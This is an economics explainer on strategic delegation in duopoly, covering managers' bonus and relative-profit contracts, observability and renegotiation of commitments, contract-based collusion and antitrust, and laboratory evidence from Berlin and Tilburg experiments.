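A sales bonus under quantity competition is a top-dog strategy, which *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page by the economist Eric Rasmusen, describes as committing to be tough so that rivals will be soft. Giving a manager a share in the rival's profit when firms set prices is a fat-cat strategy, since it makes the firm soft and the rival becomes soft in response.

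The table applies to more than contracts. Suppose that in the version of the market where each unit costs 10, firm 1 can buy a machine that lowers its unit cost to 9. If firm 2's price didn't change, the machine would add 6.9 to firm 1's profit. But firm 1 will charge less, firm 2 will cut its price in response, and the gain will shrink to 5.6. A machine that costs 6 would therefore lose money here, though it would be worth buying if firm 2 couldn't react. *Multimarket Oligopoly* contains the general result that firms whose choices are strategic complements will strategically underinvest in fixed costs.

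Fudenberg and Tirole's example of a soft investment is advertising. A firm that has advertised heavily has many customers who will buy from it anyway, and it would have to give all of them a discount to compete with a newcomer for the rest. Rasmusen (2001) remarks in notes on the article that this argument depends on the unstated assumption that the newcomer's later advertising cannot reach these customers. If the established firm has accepted that a rival will enter, heavy advertising helps it, because it signals high prices and the newcomer will set higher prices too. If it still hopes to keep the rival out, it should advertise less so that it remains willing to cut prices.

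The table doesn't apply to keeping rivals out, because a potential entrant looks at its total profit, and an incumbent's toughness always lowers that, whether the firms would go on to compete on quantity or on price. An established rival's behaviour depends instead on how much it gains from being slightly more or less aggressive. *Multimarket Oligopoly* uses this distinction to explain why earlier studies of entry had always emphasized building excess capacity.

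Rewarding a manager for restraint can soften competition from an established rival, but it can also encourage a potential rival to enter. Suppose firm 1 has the market to itself and firm 2 must pay 50 to enter. As a monopolist, firm 1 would charge 20 and earn 144. If firm 1's manager maximizes profit, firm 2 expects to earn 44.4 after entering, which doesn't cover the entry cost, so it stays out. If the manager's pay also rises with firm 2's profit, firm 2 expects to earn 58.3 and enters, and firm 1's profit falls from 144 to 45.6.

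### Staying small enough to tolerate

Restraint can also help an entrant. Gelman and Salop (1982), in *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars*, studied a newcomer that commits to a low price and a small capacity, so that the dominant firm loses less by tolerating it than by fighting it. They called this strategy judo economics because the small firm uses its opponent's size to its advantage.

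The assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to the newcomer. Its costs are no lower than the incumbent's, and every customer prefers the incumbent when prices are equal. If the newcomer could serve the whole market, the incumbent would match the newcomer's price, whatever it was, and keep all the customers. The newcomer would expect this and stay out.

Cracau and Sadrieh (2013), in *Coexistence of small and dominant firms in Bertrand competition*, give a numerical example. At a price of *p*, customers buy 100 − *p* units, and production costs nothing. Alone, the incumbent charges 50 and earns 2,500. A newcomer then enters with a capacity of 30 and a price of 14, neither of which it can change. If the incumbent matches that price, it sells 86 units and earns 1,204. If it lets the newcomer sell its 30 units, and those go to the customers willing to pay the most, the incumbent can sell 70 −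 *p* units. Its best price is then 35, which earns it 1,225, so it prefers to tolerate the newcomer, which takes in 420.

The incumbent only narrowly prefers to tolerate the newcomer. If the newcomer charged 15, the incumbent would earn 1,275 by matching, so it would match and the newcomer would sell nothing. If the newcomer charged 14 but had a capacity of 40, the incumbent would earn only 900 by tolerating it, and again would match. The newcomer needs both a small capacity, which limits what the incumbent loses by tolerating it, and a low price, which makes matching less profitable.

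The incumbent's incentive to tolerate the newcomer depends on which customers get the cheap units. Gelman and Salop thought it more realistic that these units would go at random to customers willing to pay the newcomer's price. The incumbent would then keep its price at 50, earn about 1,628, and have a much stronger incentive to leave the newcomer alone.

The strategy depends on the incumbent having to charge everyone the same price. An incumbent that could offer discounts only to the newcomer's customers would lose little by fighting, though Gelman and Salop note that the newcomer could then sell its discounted units to someone else. The strategy also depends on the newcomer staying small, but a firm might secretly add capacity or buy extra output from subcontractors. Gelman and Salop suggest that designing a product with limited appeal would make its promise to stay small more believable,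 because the firm could not win the whole market even if it changed its mind.

Cracau and Sadrieh tested the strategy in the laboratory with seven pairs of participants, each playing 20 rounds. The small firms chose an average capacity close to the predicted 30. The dominant firms tolerated them less than half the time in the first two rounds, but always did by the end. The small firms also charged more than 14 on average, and the dominant firms often allowed this even when matching the price would have earned them more. Since the same two people met in every round, this looks like cooperation that developed over repeated play, which Gelman and Salop's model does not include.

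Small firms with no cost advantage were more likely to fail when there were two dominant firms, as the theory predicts. Two competing incumbents will drive the price down to cost, so neither has a high price to protect or any reason to tolerate a newcomer.

### When the kind of competition stops mattering

Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, showed that under relative-profit contracts the outcome is the same whether managers set prices or quantities, at least when demand is linear and each unit costs the same to make. The advice to owners so far has differed between the two cases.

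In this section's market, profit-maximizing managers would reach a price of 14.29 if they set quantities, more than twice the 6.67 they reach by setting prices. A manager who sets prices takes the rival's price as fixed, so a price cut draws customers from the rival. If managers set quantities, each takes the rival's output as fixed, and the rival's price must then fall far enough to keep selling that output, which wins back some of those customers. A price cut therefore gains fewer sales, and managers have less reason to make one.

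The owners' contracts remove this difference. When managers set prices, the equilibrium contract counts each dollar of the rival's profit as 67 cents in the manager's favor, which makes the manager milder. When they set quantities, it counts each dollar as 29 cents against the manager, which makes the manager more aggressive. In both cases the price is 12 and each firm earns 67.2. Miller and Pazgal found that the same holds if one manager sets a price and the other a quantity. When writing the contract, an owner needs to know whether the *rival's* manager sets a price or a quantity.

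Here are the equilibrium prices for the three kinds of contract, with each firm's profit in brackets:

| | Managers set prices | Managers set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit only** | 6.67 (44.4) | 14.29 (73.5) |
| **Bonus or penalty for each unit sold** | 9.09 (56.2) | 10.97 (63.7) |
| **Relative profit** | 12 (67.2) | 12 (67.2) |

Each owner uses a contract to reach the most profitable outcome that the response rule of the rival's manager allows. With a relative-profit contract, an owner can give a manager the same response rule whether the manager sets prices or quantities. In this market, both owners end up with managers who let their own price rise by 67 cents for every dollar the rival adds to its price. Each owner therefore faces the same possible outcomes in either case and picks the same one.

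Bonuses and penalties for sales are less flexible because they shift a manager's rule up or down but can't change how strongly the manager responds. The middle row of the table therefore still has two different prices. Miller and Pazgal's result depends on what owners can write into contracts. It makes the distinction between price and quantity competition less fundamental than it seemed, but only for owners with enough control over how their managers respond.

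The theory predicts little when owners have even more control over their managers' incentives. If an owner can combine a weight on the rival's profit with a bonus or penalty for each unit sold, the owner can set both the level and the strength of the manager's response. Miller and Pazgal proved that any outcome with positive prices and quantities can then be an equilibrium. For example, both firms can charge 18 if each manager raises the price by 94 cents for every dollar the rival adds, or 5 if each manager cuts it by 50 cents instead. Each owner earns 79.2 at the higher price and 35 at the lower one, but in neither case could an owner earn more by changing only their own manager's contract.

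Some of these contracts are strange. The one that supports a price of 18 puts more weight on the rival's profit than on the firm's own and adds a bonus of 6 per unit sold. But the proof shows that any claim that delegation raises or lowers prices depends on an assumption about which contracts owners can use.

### Paying for market share

Real firms do pay managers for market share, which again changes the result. Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn (2007), in *A note on strategic delegation*, and Ritz separately found that when firms compete on quantity, owners earn more if both pay for market share than if both pay for sales. In the earlier quantity example, each firm earns 400 without bonuses and 288 with sales bonuses, and would earn 315 with market-share bonuses.

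This is surprising, because a contest for market share sounds fiercer than a contest for sales. Ritz explains it by how much a manager cuts output when the rival expands. When two firms are the same size, a small change in the rival's output doesn't affect how much share an extra unit wins, so the market-share part of the manager's reward gives no reason to cut output in response. A manager paid for sales cuts output by half a unit for each unit the rival adds, while one paid for market share cuts it by only 0.41. The rival's owner therefore gains less from being aggressive and offers its own manager a weaker incentive.

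A firm that pays its manager for market share also does well against one that pays its manager for sales. Ritz calculates that, with a straight-line demand curve, it takes about 56% of the market even though the two firms have identical costs. If owners can choose between the two contracts, paying for market share is better whatever the other owner does. Compared with having no bonuses, market-share bonuses raise customers' benefit by 34.6%, less than the 44% from sales bonuses.

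Owners in that market do even better with relative-profit contracts, under which each firm earns 337.5. *Managerial bonus systems in a differentiated duopoly* compares all these contracts under quantity competition and finds that relative-profit contracts are best for the owner, even when the products differ.

The evidence is shakier when managers set prices. Jansen and colleagues reported similar results for that case, but Lambertini and Kopel (2012), in *On price competition with market share delegation contracts*, found a mistake in the earlier paper's demand system, which had kept the price above cost even when the two products were identical. In this section's market, owners who can include market share in managers' contracts would penalize it. The price would be 9.27 and each firm would earn 57.0, slightly more than with sales penalties.

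### Collusion by contract

Owners gain from restraint at their customers' expense. When relative-profit contracts raise the price from 6.67 to 12, the two firms together gain 45.5, and the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay falls by 65.4. If the managers set quantities instead of prices, the same kind of contract lowers the price from 14.29 to 12, and buyers gain 24.6. A regulator should therefore look first at the sign of the weight on the rival's profit, which tends to make a manager compete harder if it is negative and less hard if it is positive.

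Delbono and Lambertini argue that a positive weight should interest antitrust authorities because it produces the same prices as a partially collusive cartel. They compare it with two firms that have no such contracts but compete repeatedly and keep their prices at 12 because any cheating would permanently return prices to 6.67. In this market, that arrangement works if each owner values a dollar in the next period at 31 cents or more. Owners who are too impatient can still get a price of 12 through their managers' contracts.

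This kind of contract also has the same effect as a shareholding in the rival. If each owner held 60% of one firm and 40% of the other, they would want a price of 12 and would not need to change their managers' incentives. Kopel and Lambertini (2012), in *On the (non) existence of a price equilibrium in delegation games*, suggest that firms could use these contracts to get around the rules limiting mergers between competitors, and say that the authorities should prosecute them as cartels.

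Prosecution may be harder than that suggests. The main American law against price-fixing applies to agreements between competitors, and here the owners don't need one. Each owner gains only 1.2 by signing the contract alone, but that is still a gain, and it is larger if the other owner signs too. A ban on positive weights would avoid the need to prove an agreement, but it would not restore ordinary competition, because the owners could penalize sales instead. In this market, the price would then be 9.09, and buyers would recover a little over half of what they had lost.

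Delbono and Lambertini are more hopeful about detection. Large corporations generally have to disclose how they pay their executives. Capacity is also a clue, since a firm holding back from price cuts will tend to leave capacity idle or dismantle it, while one with an aggressive manager will expand.

Kopel and Lambertini also object that the price of 12 isn't stable. If firm 2 charges 12, firm 1 could charge 8.80 and earn 77.4 instead of 67.2, while firm 2's profit would drop to 36.5. They conclude that Miller and Pazgal's equilibrium does not exist when managers set prices.

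That conclusion is too strong if the contracts are public and binding. Firm 1's manager would not choose 8.80, because his contract counts firm 2's losses against him and his score would fall. Firm 1's owner would not gain by openly switching to a contract based on profit alone, because firm 2's manager would see the change and charge less, leaving firm 1 with 58.3. Lambertini's later article with Delbono takes Miller and Pazgal's equilibrium as given. But the objection holds if firm 1's owner and manager can rewrite the contract in private after firm 2 has settled on its price. Firm 2 would then find out only when its customers left, and firm 1's owner and manager would have 10.2 to share.

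## Whether rivals can see the commitment and owners can undo it

A sales bonus lowers the owner's profit if rivals don't know about it. Suppose that in the market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make, firm 1's owner secretly offers the manager 12 for every unit sold. Firm 2 expects a profit-maximizing rival and makes 20 units. Firm 1's manager makes 26, the price falls to 54, and the firm earns 364, compared with 400 without the bonus. If firm 2 could see the bonus, it would make only 16 units, and firm 1 would make 28 and earn 448.

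Secret restraint also lowers the firm's profit. In the market where firms set prices and production costs nothing, a manager whose score puts a weight of 0.4 on the rival's profit would charge 8.44, while the rival, not knowing this, would still charge 6.67. The firm would earn 41.3 instead of 44.4.

Firm 2 would be unwise to act on a guess that firm 1 pays a bonus. If firm 2 expects a bonus of 12 a unit and makes 16 units, firm 1's owner can secretly drop the bonus. Firm 1's manager will then make 22 units, and the firm will earn 484 instead of 448. Owners also gain by secretly dropping bonuses when both pay them. If both pay 12 a unit, each firm earns 288, but an owner who secretly stops paying earns 324. With secret contracts, the only equilibrium has no bonuses, and each firm makes 20 units and earns 400.

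The two owners prefer that to the 288 they earn when the contracts are public. Owners who compete on price and use relative-profit contracts prefer public contracts, because secrecy would cut each firm's profit from 67.2 to 44.4. A law that made firms publish their managers' contracts could therefore lower prices in the first market and raise them in the second.

### Contracts that rivals can deduce

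Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can ever commit anyone. The answer was no under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between an owner and a manager, such as getting the manager to work hard. The owner and the manager must also have the same preferences over income and effort. Secret delegation then leaves the game with the same equilibria as before. (Game theorists call equilibria of this basic kind Nash equilibria.)

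Katz added that these conditions typically don't hold. Owners often pay bonuses because they can't watch their managers or because they want to share risk with them, and a contract written only for those reasons can commit the firm as a side effect.

Suppose managers in the quantity market neglect their customers unless they receive a commission of 12 a unit, and this neglect would cost a firm 50. The commission leads a manager to make 6 units more than is best for profit, which costs the firm 36 whatever its rival produces. Firm 1's owner will pay the commission even in secret, because it prevents the larger loss of 50. If firm 2 knows about the neglect and what it would cost, it can infer that firm 1 pays the commission without seeing the contract, and it will cut its output to 16. Firm 1 then earns 448, as it would with a public bonus. An owner whose incentives are standard in the industry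 therefore has less need to publish them than one whose incentives are unusual.

Economists disagree about how much rivals can see. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos quote an argument by Scalera and Zazzaro (2008) that firms competing to hire managers probably declare the terms publicly, and that many countries require listed companies to announce what they pay managers. Katz doubted that such announcements help much, because they give the amount paid but not the formula used to set it. If a manager receives 2 million after a year in which profit and sales both rose, a rival can't tell which the owner was rewarding. However, a 2006 American rule made companies explain more of the reasoning behind executives' pay.

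### A report that is nearly always right

A rival may also have good but imperfect information about a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of the rival misreading the commitment can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs in Bagwell's example. A leader either expands its output or holds it steady, and a follower either yields or holds steady. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

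| | Follower yields | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader holds, because it gets 1 more by holding than by expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower then holds too, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, it will yield if the leader expands and hold if the leader holds. The leader therefore expands and gets 5.

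Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's move, and the report is right 99% of the time. If the follower is certain the leader will expand, it will treat a report of holding as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader would do better by holding, which earns it 6, so the follower can't be certain. If the follower is certain the leader will hold, it will ignore any report of expansion, and the leader has no reason to expand. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes gives them 4 each, the same as if there were no report.

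In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. A report of holding is then as likely to be wrong (99% × 1%) as right (1% × 99%), so the follower is indifferent about how to respond to it. The follower yields to that report 49% of the time and always yields to a report of expansion. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost the full 5. Turocy calculated that such an equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time, and that even at 75% the leader gets 4.5.

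There is a third equilibrium, in which the leader expands only 1% of the time, so van Damme and Hurkens also needed a reason to expect the favorable equilibrium. They offered a theory of equilibrium selection that selects it.

The favorable equilibrium looks contrived because the leader has to hold exactly as often as the report is wrong, and gains nothing by getting this frequency right. Ordinary doubt about what the leader will do has the same effect. If the follower thinks the leader holds more than 1% of the time, by mistake or for reasons of its own, a report of holding is more likely to be right than wrong. The follower should then believe the report either way, and the leader should expand.

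This seems to have happened in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller 1998), where students in Berlin played a very similar game for money. Each student played five rounds, each with a new partner. When reports were 99% accurate, the number of leaders who expanded rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the last. With 90% accuracy it rose from 7 to 14, and in an additional session of ten rounds it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. In all the games with unreliable reports, followers who heard that the leader had expanded yielded in all but 16 of 212 cases. Even in the final rounds, leaders chose not to expand more often than the reports were wrong, so followers were right to trust the reports.

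Huck and Müller suspected that with more than two outputs to choose from, the leader might keep only part of the advantage. Still, a small risk that rivals will misunderstand what a firm will do is probably not a serious problem for the firm.

### When looking costs money

Morgan and Várdy (2013) showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, including ordinary quantity competition, if a follower must pay even a small amount to observe the leader's move, the leader is no better off than if the move were invisible.

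The follower will pay to see the leader's move only if it can't already predict it. In Bagwell's game the leader can be unpredictable by randomizing between two moves. But in the quantity market a firm can choose any output, and its profit rises with output to a single peak and then falls. The leader therefore has one best output, however likely the follower is to look, and no reason to randomize. The follower can work out that output, so it doesn't pay to look, and both firms make 20 units.

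Here, too, the value of commitment returns if players are not perfectly rational, as Morgan and Várdy found. It can also return for perfectly rational players in a different setting. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied contests in which the second mover can buy a more or less precise report, and found a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite Maggi's 1999 result that a leader with private information can keep an advantage under imperfect observation. For example, if firm 1's costs vary and only firm 1 knows them, firm 2 does need a report to predict what firm 1 will make.

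Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, showed that mixed strategies don't preserve the advantage of a leader who has to buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. The leader will randomize only if its options are equally good, and the supplier could make one option better by changing the price slightly.

These results depend on fine details of who knows what, and a firm's owner is unlikely to know those details precisely. The owner should therefore make the commitment easy for rivals to check, for instance by publishing the contract and paying an auditor to confirm it.

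### Hiring an agent as a signal

An owner can gain from a contract even if rivals probably won't see it. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found that the benefit depends on how likely rivals are to see the contract, whether the players meet repeatedly, and whether the owner gives the delegate an incentive scheme or a fixed plan to follow.

In the quantity market, suppose there is some chance that firm 2 sees firm 1's contract, that it otherwise assumes there is no bonus, and that firm 1's manager knows which is the case. If the chance is 10%, the best bonus is about 1.3 a unit, which adds less than half a unit to the usual profit of 400. If the chance is 50%, the best bonus is 7.1 and adds about 12. If firm 2 is sure to see the contract, the best bonus is 15 and adds 50. The owner always gains something, because a very small bonus costs almost nothing when firm 2 doesn't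 see it. A 10% chance that the rival sees the contract can therefore be worth more to the owner than a report that is always available and 99% accurate, if the rival is so sure of its expectations that it ignores the report.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002) argued in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that even a secret contract can work if the rival can see that the player has hired someone. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who hasn't hired anyone will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

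The responder can instead pay an agent to decide. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing $1 and accepting $5, while a weak one rewards the agent for accepting either. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract, and will offer $5 if they think the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should be confident that it is tough, because nobody would pay an agent to accept $1 when they could accept it themselves for free. If the agent costs $1 in total, the responder ends up with $4 instead of $1.

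Their general result requires that only one side can delegate, that hiring is cheap, and that nobody can change the contract once play has begun. The players must also move in sequence, and the original game must have a Nash equilibrium that is better for the delegating player but depends on a threat that this player would not carry out in person. These last two conditions rule out the quantity market, where the managers choose at the same time and the only Nash equilibrium is 20 units each. The result does cover the earlier entry example, in which firm A stays out if it expects firm B to fight.

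Even there, the argument requires A to infer a great deal from B's decision to hire a manager. Companies hire managers for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with deterring entrants. Koçkesen and Ok also acknowledge a weakness in the reasoning. Against any given offer, a secret tough contract never does better than a weak one, and it does worse if the offer is $1. A proposer who assumes that people avoid such choices would not expect the tough contract. This objection no longer holds if there is even a tiny chance that the proposer will see the contract.

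The laboratory evidence is discouraging. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested a similar bargaining game and found that responders who used an agent with an unobserved contract received a smaller share, because proposers thought the agents were more willing to accept tough offers. Koçkesen and Ok consider that inference unreasonable.

### Why owners and managers rewrite contracts

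Showing rivals a manager's contract has little effect if the owner and manager can rewrite it in private. Suppose firm 2 has seen firm 1's bonus of 12 and has committed to making 16 units. Firm 1 would then earn 36 more if its manager made 22 units instead of 28. The manager's score would fall by 36, but a manager who receives 1% of the score would lose only 0.36, which the owner can easily make up, so both gain by replacing the contract. Firm 2 can foresee this, so it ignores the bonus and makes 20 units.

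Firm B's contract in the entry example has the same weakness. As Gerratana and Koçkesen explain in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2009), a contract that its signers can freely renegotiate has no strategic effect, whether or not rivals can see it.

A commitment therefore needs some obstacle to renegotiation. In a 1988 model by Dewatripont, which Gerratana and Koçkesen describe, the obstacle is private information. An established firm signs a contract with its labor union, and a potential entrant sees the contract and decides whether to enter. The union can then offer the firm a new contract, but by then the firm has learned something about its own situation that the union doesn't know.

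An example with invented figures shows how this can deter entry. In the earlier example, firm B earned 3 million less by fighting an entrant than by accommodating it. Now suppose B's contract with its union obliges it to fight, and release from the contract is worth 3 million to B only on average. It is worth 1 million in three cases out of four and 9 million in the fourth, and only B knows which case it is in. If the union asks for 1 million, B always agrees. If the union asks for 9 million, B agrees a quarter of the time, which gives the union an average of 2.25 million. The union therefore asks for 9 million, and the contract survives three times out of four. If firm A entered, it would lose 2 million in those cases and gain 4 million in the others, an average loss of half a million, so it stays out.

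This works only if the union gets one chance to name its price. If it could later ask for less, B would have a reason to wait, and the contract would be less likely to survive.

Gerratana and Koçkesen study a different obstacle, which is that the third party can't see what the rival has done. In one of their examples, a responder can receive an offer worth either 1 or 3. Suppose the responder has promised to pay a third party 1 after accepting any offer. Accepting the low offer would leave the responder with nothing, so the responder is willing to refuse it, and the proposer makes the high one. If the proposer made the low offer anyway, the responder and the third party would both gain by reducing the fee to one half. But the responder would ask for the same reduction after a high offer, and the third party can't tell which offer was made, so it refuses to lower the fee. In another of their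 examples, no such contract survives, so the third party's ignorance is not always enough to preserve the commitment.

In a 1995 model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, an owner publicly announces a contract and may then secretly renegotiate it with the agent before the agent acquires private information. The agent can insist on the announced contract, so any secret replacement must be at least as good for the agent. Gerratana and Koçkesen report that whether the announcement has any commitment value depends on whether the players' choices are strategic substitutes or complements, and on whether each side's actions help or harm the other. They also cite a 1993 paper by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, in which some contracts survive because the parties can't transfer benefits to each other, so one may be unable to compensate the other for agreeing to a change.

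### Which commitments are hardest to undo

Firms can also commit themselves by means other than managers' pay. The table shows whether rivals can usually see each commitment and whether owners can usually undo it, though the details vary by country and document.

| Device | What rivals can see | Who must agree to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The published text | The company alone |
| Pay contract | Often only the amounts paid | The owner and the manager |
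| Charter | The text, which is usually public | Directors and shareholders |
| Debt | Totals in published accounts | The lenders, unless the firm can repay early |
| Trust | The deed, if the trustees publish it | The trustees, and sometimes a court |
| Technology | The plant, but perhaps not how it works | Nobody, but the firm may lose what it spent |
| Law | The full text | The legislature |

A commitment is weak if the people who can release the firm from it are willing to do so. A company can revise a policy whenever it likes, as AI companies have done with some of their safety commitments. Changing a charter takes longer and attracts attention, which may give rivals time to react, but the shareholders who vote on the change are often the people who would profit from it. A trust can be stronger if the trustees owe their duties to someone other than the shareholders and can't lawfully accept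 payment for their consent. This restriction resembles the obstacle in Bensaid and Gary-Bobo's model.

Debt can have the same effect as a sales bonus, as Brander and Lewis showed in 1986. In the quantity market, suppose firm 1's unit cost is equally likely to be 30 or 50, and it must choose its output before learning which. It must also repay a debt of 400 from its profit. If the cost is 50, the profit will be less than 400 and the lenders will take all of it. The shareholders therefore care only about the case where the cost is 30, and they choose output as if that cost were certain, which has the same effect as a bonus of 10 a unit. Firm 1 makes 26.7 units, firm 2 cuts back to 16.7, and firm 1's average profit before repayment rises from 400 to 444. If the lenders paid a fair price for their claim, the original owners receive the whole gain.

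Once firm 2 has cut back, firm 1's shareholders and lenders could together earn another 25 by agreeing to produce less. A single bank might agree to this, but a thousand bondholders would be harder to bring together. Schelling's house buyer would do better to bet with many people than with one for the same reason.

Unlike a contract with a manager or a bank, an investment in technology may leave a firm with nobody to renegotiate with. A firm that has built a large factory can leave it idle, but it can't recover the money by signing a new agreement. Technology is better for committing a firm to expand than to stay small, since the firm can usually build more later. *Observability, Commitment and Flexibility* shows that flexible technology can help or hurt a firm strategically, depending on the industry, and that whether rivals can observe each other's technology affects what they choose.

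The harder a commitment is to undo, however, the more the firm loses if circumstances change for reasons unrelated to its rivals. In the earlier example with uncertain costs, an owner who ordered a fixed output earned 100 less on average than one who let the manager adjust it.

A law is among the hardest commitments to undo, but a firm can't enact one itself, and a law usually binds the firm's rivals too. A ban on sales bonuses, for instance, would help both owners in the quantity market but give neither an advantage over the other.

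### When contracts can depend on each other

Contracts that are fully visible and permanent create a different difficulty, because owners can then commit to almost anything. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that when everyone knows all the contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. For two owners in the quantity market, one such outcome is for each firm to make 15 units and earn 450, half of what a monopolist would earn.

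Delegation can support that outcome through a simple pair of contracts. Suppose each owner pays the manager only if the firm earns at least 450. The two firms can earn at most 900 together, so both managers get paid only if each firm makes 15 units. If firm 1's owner switches to an ordinary profit-based contract, firm 2's manager can reach the target only if firm 2 makes 30 units and firm 1 makes 15. If the managers settle on those outputs, firm 1 earns 225, half of what it earned before the switch.

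These contracts alone don't guarantee cooperation. For example, both managers might make 30 units, and then neither could reach the target by changing only their own output. Fershtman and colleagues' result is stronger because the chosen outcome is the only one possible.

Owners have still more options if their contracts can refer to each other. An owner could promise to pay no sales bonus if the rival's owner makes the same promise, and to pay 12 a unit otherwise. If both do this, neither pays a bonus and each firm earns 400. An owner who replaces the promise with a bonus triggers the rival's bonus of 12 a unit, and can then earn at most 288. The owners can therefore avoid the prisoner's dilemma in a single round, without the repeated dealings that an informal pact would need.

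Such contracts are awkward to write because what each requires depends on the other. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2023) traces this problem to McAfee, who called it an infinite regress in 1993. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2009) deals with it by requiring every contract to be expressible in a formal language, so that contracts can refer precisely to one another. Similar questions arise for AI agents that can read only part of each other's code.

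Once owners can write contracts like these, the theory rules out far fewer outcomes. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes the result by Fershtman and colleagues as a partial folk theorem. A folk theorem is a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

Public renegotiation can also widen the range of possible outcomes. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two firms that compete on quantity and can revise their contracts before the final terms become public and the managers compete. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can coordinate on any market equilibrium that gives each of them at least the profit they would get without renegotiation. In the quantity market, that profit is 288 each, and the possible outcomes include one in which each earns 450. The price could be 52, as it is when both owners offer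 ordinary sales bonuses, or the monopoly price of 70.

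## Evidence from laboratory markets and executive pay

Economists have tested strategic delegation in the laboratory and with data on real companies. In a laboratory market, students play owners and managers for money, and the experimenter knows how each firm's profit depends on what its rival does. Real companies have far more at stake, but researchers have to infer what kind of competition a company faces and why its board pays the chief executive as it does.

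### Why owners refused the sales bonus

*Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) reports an experiment in which 72 students in Berlin faced a simplified version of the choice that Fershtman and Judd's owners face. Each market had two owners and two managers, and the payoffs closely matched the earlier example of quantity competition. In each of 15 "years", both owners chose between a bonus of 12 a unit and a contract that rewarded profit alone. Everyone saw the contracts, and each manager then chose to make 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. The experimenters did not deduct managers' pay from owners' profits, so owners could not save money by withholding the bonus.

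The experiment had three versions, with 24 students in each. In the first, the same two firms competed throughout, and the managers chose an output four times a year. In the second, firms faced a new rival each year. The experimenters added the third, with a new rival and only one output decision each year, to give the theory its best chance of holding.

| | Theory | Same rival | New rival each year | New rival, one decision a year |
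|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners' choices that were for the bonus** | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| **Output without a bonus, against a rival with one** | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| **Output with a bonus, against a rival without one** | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| **Owner's profit: neither offers a bonus** | 400 | 420 | 430 | 380 |
| **Owner's profit: only this owner offers one** | 448 | 310 | 350 | 340 |
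| **Owner's profit: only the rival offers one** | 256 | 290 | 310 | 270 |
| **Owner's profit: both offer one** | 288 | 270 | 280 | 240 |

The last three columns give the profits implied by the average outputs, rounded to the nearest 10. The average profits that owners actually received can differ slightly. With the same rival throughout, an owner who alone offered the bonus averaged 293 and the other owner averaged 272. In all three versions, owners did better by refusing the bonus whatever the rival did, so the prisoner's dilemma had disappeared.

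The advantage of offering a bonus disappeared because the managers without one did not cut output. In theory, they should have gone from 20 units to 16 when the rival owner offered a bonus, but in the experiment they made more than 20. The managers with a bonus made fewer than the predicted 28 units, but most of this shortfall was a sensible response to a rival who would not cut back. Against a rival making 23 units, a manager with a bonus of 12 does best by making 24.5, and the average was 24.3.

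The manager gave up little profit by refusing to give way. When the rival makes 24.3 units, a manager maximizes profit by making about 18, which would earn the firm 319. The manager instead made 23 and earned 292, losing 27 but reducing the other firm's profit by about 125. Followers in Huck and Müller's earlier Berlin experiment nearly always yielded when they heard that the leader had expanded, but in Bagwell's version of the game a follower who refuses loses half its payoff. People may be more willing to punish an aggressive rival when it costs them 8% of their profit than when it costs them 50%.

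Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their rivals. They also considered whether the owners were cooperating with each other, as people often do in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation probably explains some of the early refusals, but it usually fades in such experiments, and here refusals became more common in two of the three versions. In the second version, no owner offered the bonus in any of the last five years, even though the rival kept changing.

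The experiment has limits as evidence about companies. Owners could offer a bonus of 12 or nothing, and a smaller bonus might have provoked less retaliation. Both owners offered the bonus in only 13 of the 270 market-years, so the last row of the table is based on very few observations. The firms were also identical, which makes an unequal outcome look unfair. Huck and colleagues thought the theory might predict behavior better when firms' costs differ.

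### Quantity and price in the same laboratory

Later experiments on quantity competition came closer to the theory. According to Potters and Yang's *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (2019), Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2016) found that owners made their managers more aggressive by reducing the managers' pay when the competitor's profit rose. Potters and Yang tested both aggression and restraint in their own experiment, with 180 participants at Tilburg University.

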